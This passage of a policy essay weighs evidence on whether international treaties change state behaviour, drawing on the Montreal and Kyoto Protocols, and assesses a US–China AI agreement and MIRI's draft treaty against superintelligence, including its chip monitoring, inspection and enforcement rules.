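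The finding on enforcement is weaker than it sounds, because outside trade and finance it rests on two treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reported that 9 of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement clauses, as did 2 of the 5 environmental ones and none of the other 28. The reviewers had planned the comparison in advance, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so they did not simply search their results for a pattern. But that plan included "naming and shaming" as a form of enforcement, while the published summary gives only harsher examples.

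The review also covers only treaties among three or more countries, so it leaves out the agreements most like an American–Chinese deal on AI, such as the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union.

Its result on human rights is especially hard to interpret. The treaty with the most harmful apparent effects was the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with more child labour and worse human rights practices. But every country except the United States has joined, so researchers have almost no non-members to compare with members. Measurement is also a problem. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that human rights monitors have become stricter over the decades, which makes governments appear to improve less than they have. After he corrected for this, countries that had joined the UN's torture convention looked better rather than worse. Chilton and Posner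 (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, warned of the opposite mistake. Ratifications and the corrected human rights scores have both risen for decades, so they could look connected even if neither caused the other.

An AI agreement would create the same difficulty. If inspectors started looking for untested training runs in 2028, the number of known violations would probably go up even if the true number fell.

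Even in trade, the evidence is more mixed than the review suggests. Andrew Rose found in 2004 that joining the World Trade Organization or its predecessor had little clear effect on how much countries traded. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* has since collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers. They vary widely and some are negative, but on average the effect is positive. Trade agreements may show positive effects because each member can withdraw a benefit that the others want, or because governments mostly sign them when exporters at home already want more trade.

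The reviewers also found larger effects around the time governments signed a treaty than when they ratified it or it entered into force. They suggest that negotiating and signing change officials' views. The IMF data suggest that treaties may deserve less credit, since governments that had already changed course would show the same pattern.

### Whether voters care

Voters who dislike broken promises might hold an elected government to a treaty. Experiments can test this without the selection problem, because researchers choose at random who hears about the treaty. Michael Tomz (2008) found that people were much more likely to oppose a policy if they heard that it would violate international law. But when Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg (2016) told Americans that torture was illegal under international or constitutional law, support for torture did not fall by a statistically significant amount.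 In Turkey, Kevin Cope and Charles Crabtree (2020) found that reminding people of their country's legal duties to refugees made them less willing to accept refugees.

Legal promises seem to affect public opinion most when people don't already have strong feelings about the subject. Many Americans have no firm view on rules for training AI, so a treaty might influence them at first, though that could change if politicians described it as a gift to China. In an experiment on autonomous weapons, Michael Horowitz (2016) found that Americans became more willing to develop them when they heard that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Similarly, a credible report of Chinese cheating could quickly reduce public support for American compliance. Chinese voters can't remove a government that breaks its word, so public opinion would constrain the United States more than China.

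### Montreal and Kyoto

Two environmental treaties had very different results. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country has joined, and the parties have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut greenhouse gases by about 5% on average from 1990 levels by 2008–2012, but global carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

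| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| **Trade with outsiders** | Parties had to stop importing the chemicals from countries that had not joined | No restrictions |
| **Poorer countries** | Ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund to pay for the switch | No limits, but rich countries could pay for projects there and count the savings |
| **Substitutes** | Available or close for most uses | More expensive than fossil fuels for most uses |
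| **Entry into force** | 11 ratifications covering two-thirds of world consumption, which took 15 months | 55 ratifications, including industrial countries with 55% of that group's emissions, which took seven years |
| **National law** | The US had banned most CFC sprays in 1978 and passed a wider law in 1990 | The EU started a market in emission permits in 2005, but the US Congress passed no law |

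The difference in cost may explain most of this. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) compares the estimates available to American officials for each treaty. Cutting CFCs under the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancers. The country would have gained hugely even if it had acted alone. The Kyoto Protocol was estimated to cost it $325 billion and bring only $12 billion in benefits. The Kyoto estimates probably understated the damage from climate change, but they help explain why the United States signed the protocol and never ratified it.

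DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, faced possible limits at home and came to prefer an international agreement that would bind its foreign competitors too. The prospect of limits also made substitutes worth developing, so the cheap substitutes that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed were partly a result of the protocol and its negotiations.

Low costs explain less about why poorer countries joined the Montreal Protocol, since they had done little to cause ozone depletion and wanted cheap refrigerators. Governments offered a fund of $160 million for the first three years and promised up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined, which both soon did. South Korea, which was expanding its own CFC production, joined in 1992, and the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members were probably an important reason. Those restrictions were rarely used because almost every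 country joined.

The Kyoto Protocol shows that an agreement can be weak even when compliance is high. Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that took part fully in the first period met their obligations, though some had to buy credits from others. Russia met its target easily because its industry had collapsed after 1990. Canada's emissions were far above its limit, and it withdrew. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) estimated that the protocol cut emissions inside the countries with limits by about 7%. But those countries imported more goods whose production caused emissions elsewhere, and their total carbon footprint did not fall. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if developers moved their training runs to countries outside it.

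The rules for when a treaty takes effect also mattered. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the protocol could reach its 55% threshold only if Russia joined. Russia used this position to win European support for its entry to the World Trade Organization. A threshold protects countries from acting alone, but it can also give one reluctant government a lot of bargaining power.

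### Five conditions, and whether AI meets them

The two protocols differ in too many ways to show which feature mattered most, and the review of 224 studies is a rough guide at best. Still, the evidence points to five conditions under which an agreement is more likely to change what states do:

1. A few producers control something that a country would need to break the rule.
2. Members enjoy benefits that they can withhold from outsiders and violators.
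3. Each country's own law carries out the rule, ideally taking effect when others have acted.
4. Other governments can detect a breach before it pays off.
5. Compliance is cheap compared with the harm it prevents.

Hoffman and Røttingen (2015) offer a similar list for agreements on health. They looked for incentives that match governments' interests, institutions that promote compliance or punish breaches, and well-funded groups that push governments to act. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* uses their list in its evaluation of a voluntary code on recruiting foreign health workers. Four years after the code's adoption, most of the people interviewed in four rich countries reported no significant policy change because of it.

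Of these conditions, AI comes closest to meeting the first. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines used to produce them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips need. Governments could count chips at the factory, much as the Montreal Protocol counted CFCs through production, imports and exports instead of inspecting every refrigerator. Control of the chip supply is far from complete, because Huawei has its own supply chain and smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. The condition will also matter less if better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous model needs.

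The second condition holds for most countries but only weakly for the two that matter most. The United States and its allies could make access to chips depend on joining an agreement, which would give a country such as Brazil or Indonesia a strong reason to join. China would have less reason, because it already does without the best American chips and is building its own. Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Trading Human Rights* (2005) gives some support to this kind of bargain. It found that trade agreements that tied benefits to human rights standards reduced repression more than human rights treaties did, although governments that planned to continue repression may have avoided those agreements.

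AI does not yet meet the third condition, but governments could change that without any new technology. Congress could pass the testing rule now and delay its start until the president certified that China had an equivalent rule in force. Senators who fear a one-sided pause could then vote for the rule without risking such a pause, and Chinese negotiators would know that no later Senate vote could block the deal. Deciding what counts as equivalent would be difficult. In 2007 the European Union offered to cut its emissions by 30% instead of 20% by 2020 if other rich countries made comparable efforts, but it never adopted the higher target. A president who disliked the testing rule could likewise refuse to certify that China's rule was equivalent.

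The global minimum tax on companies uses national laws more aggressively. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a rate of at least 15%. If one country taxes a large company below that rate, other countries that have passed the rules can collect the difference, so a government that stays out loses revenue without attracting much business. But in June 2025, after Congress threatened a retaliatory tax, the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from the main parts of the system. Linked national laws can put much more pressure on a small country that refuses to join than on the United States.

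Violations of an AI agreement would be harder to detect early than violations in most of the cases so far. Atmospheric scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. A second team traced around half the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. The Montreal Protocol could survive a delay of several years because a few illegal factories damage the ozone layer slowly. A training run may take only weeks or months, and foreign scientists cannot detect it by measuring gases in the air.

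How burdensome a government finds compliance depends on the rule and on how much danger the government sees in AI. Waiting two or three months before each large training run would be much less burdensome than a permanent ban, particularly if developers could keep selling their existing models. An official who sees a serious chance of catastrophe would consider either burden small, while one who sees none would view even the wait much as American senators viewed the Kyoto Protocol. AI has no equivalent yet of DuPont's substitutes for CFCs. Anthropic does want rules that would also bind its competitors, but a safe way to build much stronger models would do more to reduce the burden of an agreement.

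### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its rules are specific enough to compare with the five conditions. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than DeepSeek used for a leading model in 2024. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in writing. People could keep using existing models. The treaty would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

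The draft relies most heavily on the concentrated supply of chips. Within 120 days, governments would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored building. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The draft would also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers build stronger models under the same limit.

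Under the draft treaty, countries that didn't join could not normally buy AI chips or the machines to make them. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions but leaves a gap, since outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries. The draft also offers poorer countries no fund like Montreal's, though its commentary suggests rewarding members with security and access to AI infrastructure. In return, members would give up a lot of control. Only the United States and China would sit on the governing council at first, and they could amend the treaty for everyone, so countries such as India or France might reasonably hesitate to sign.

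The draft requires each member to pass laws with penalties for banned research. It has no article on when it enters into force, although several of its deadlines run from that date. By default, it would take effect only once every negotiating state had consented, so one reluctant government could delay it indefinitely. A threshold like the Montreal Protocol's, perhaps requiring consent from the United States, China, and states that together hold a large share of the world's AI chips, would solve this.

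Under the plan, detection depends on inspectors finding hidden chips before anyone can use them to complete a banned run. The table compares how long a cluster of a given size would need for such a run with the deadline for finding all clusters of that size.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
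| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines leave so little margin that if inspectors found a cluster of 1,000 chips three days late, it could already have finished a banned training run. One such run would probably produce a model weaker than those already on sale, so a short delay would not be a disaster. A cluster that stayed hidden for years would be much more dangerous, and according to the draft's commentary, clusters of fewer than 100 chips are likely to be hard to find.

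The most serious weakness in MIRI's draft is that the United States and China could each block a surprise inspection of an undeclared site on its own territory, because the inspection would need the consent of both. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, though no member has ever requested one. The council in MIRI's draft would also have to agree before it could declare a violation or call for sanctions, which gives the accused country a second veto.

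If China refused an inspection, the United States could still rely on its own intelligence and impose sanctions by itself. The draft also lets members sabotage or bomb AI facilities as a last resort and asks other members not to treat this as aggression. China seems very unlikely to accept an American strike on those terms. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable all its large chip clusters first. This requirement might restrain a small country, but nobody could make the United States or China comply.

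The draft therefore seems better suited to stopping third countries than to restraining its two most important members. The commentary concedes that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and that the United States would lose its technological lead under it. It outlines a slower route that starts with a joint declaration, followed by notice of large training runs and later by verified limits.

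Negotiators could fix the inspection rule more easily than the politics. They could give each country a fixed number of inspections a year that the other may not refuse, as New START did with its 18. The draft already caps surprise inspections at 20 a year in any one country, so the change would mainly be that countries could no longer refuse them. Removing the suspect's vote instead would not work in a council of two, because the accuser would then decide alone.
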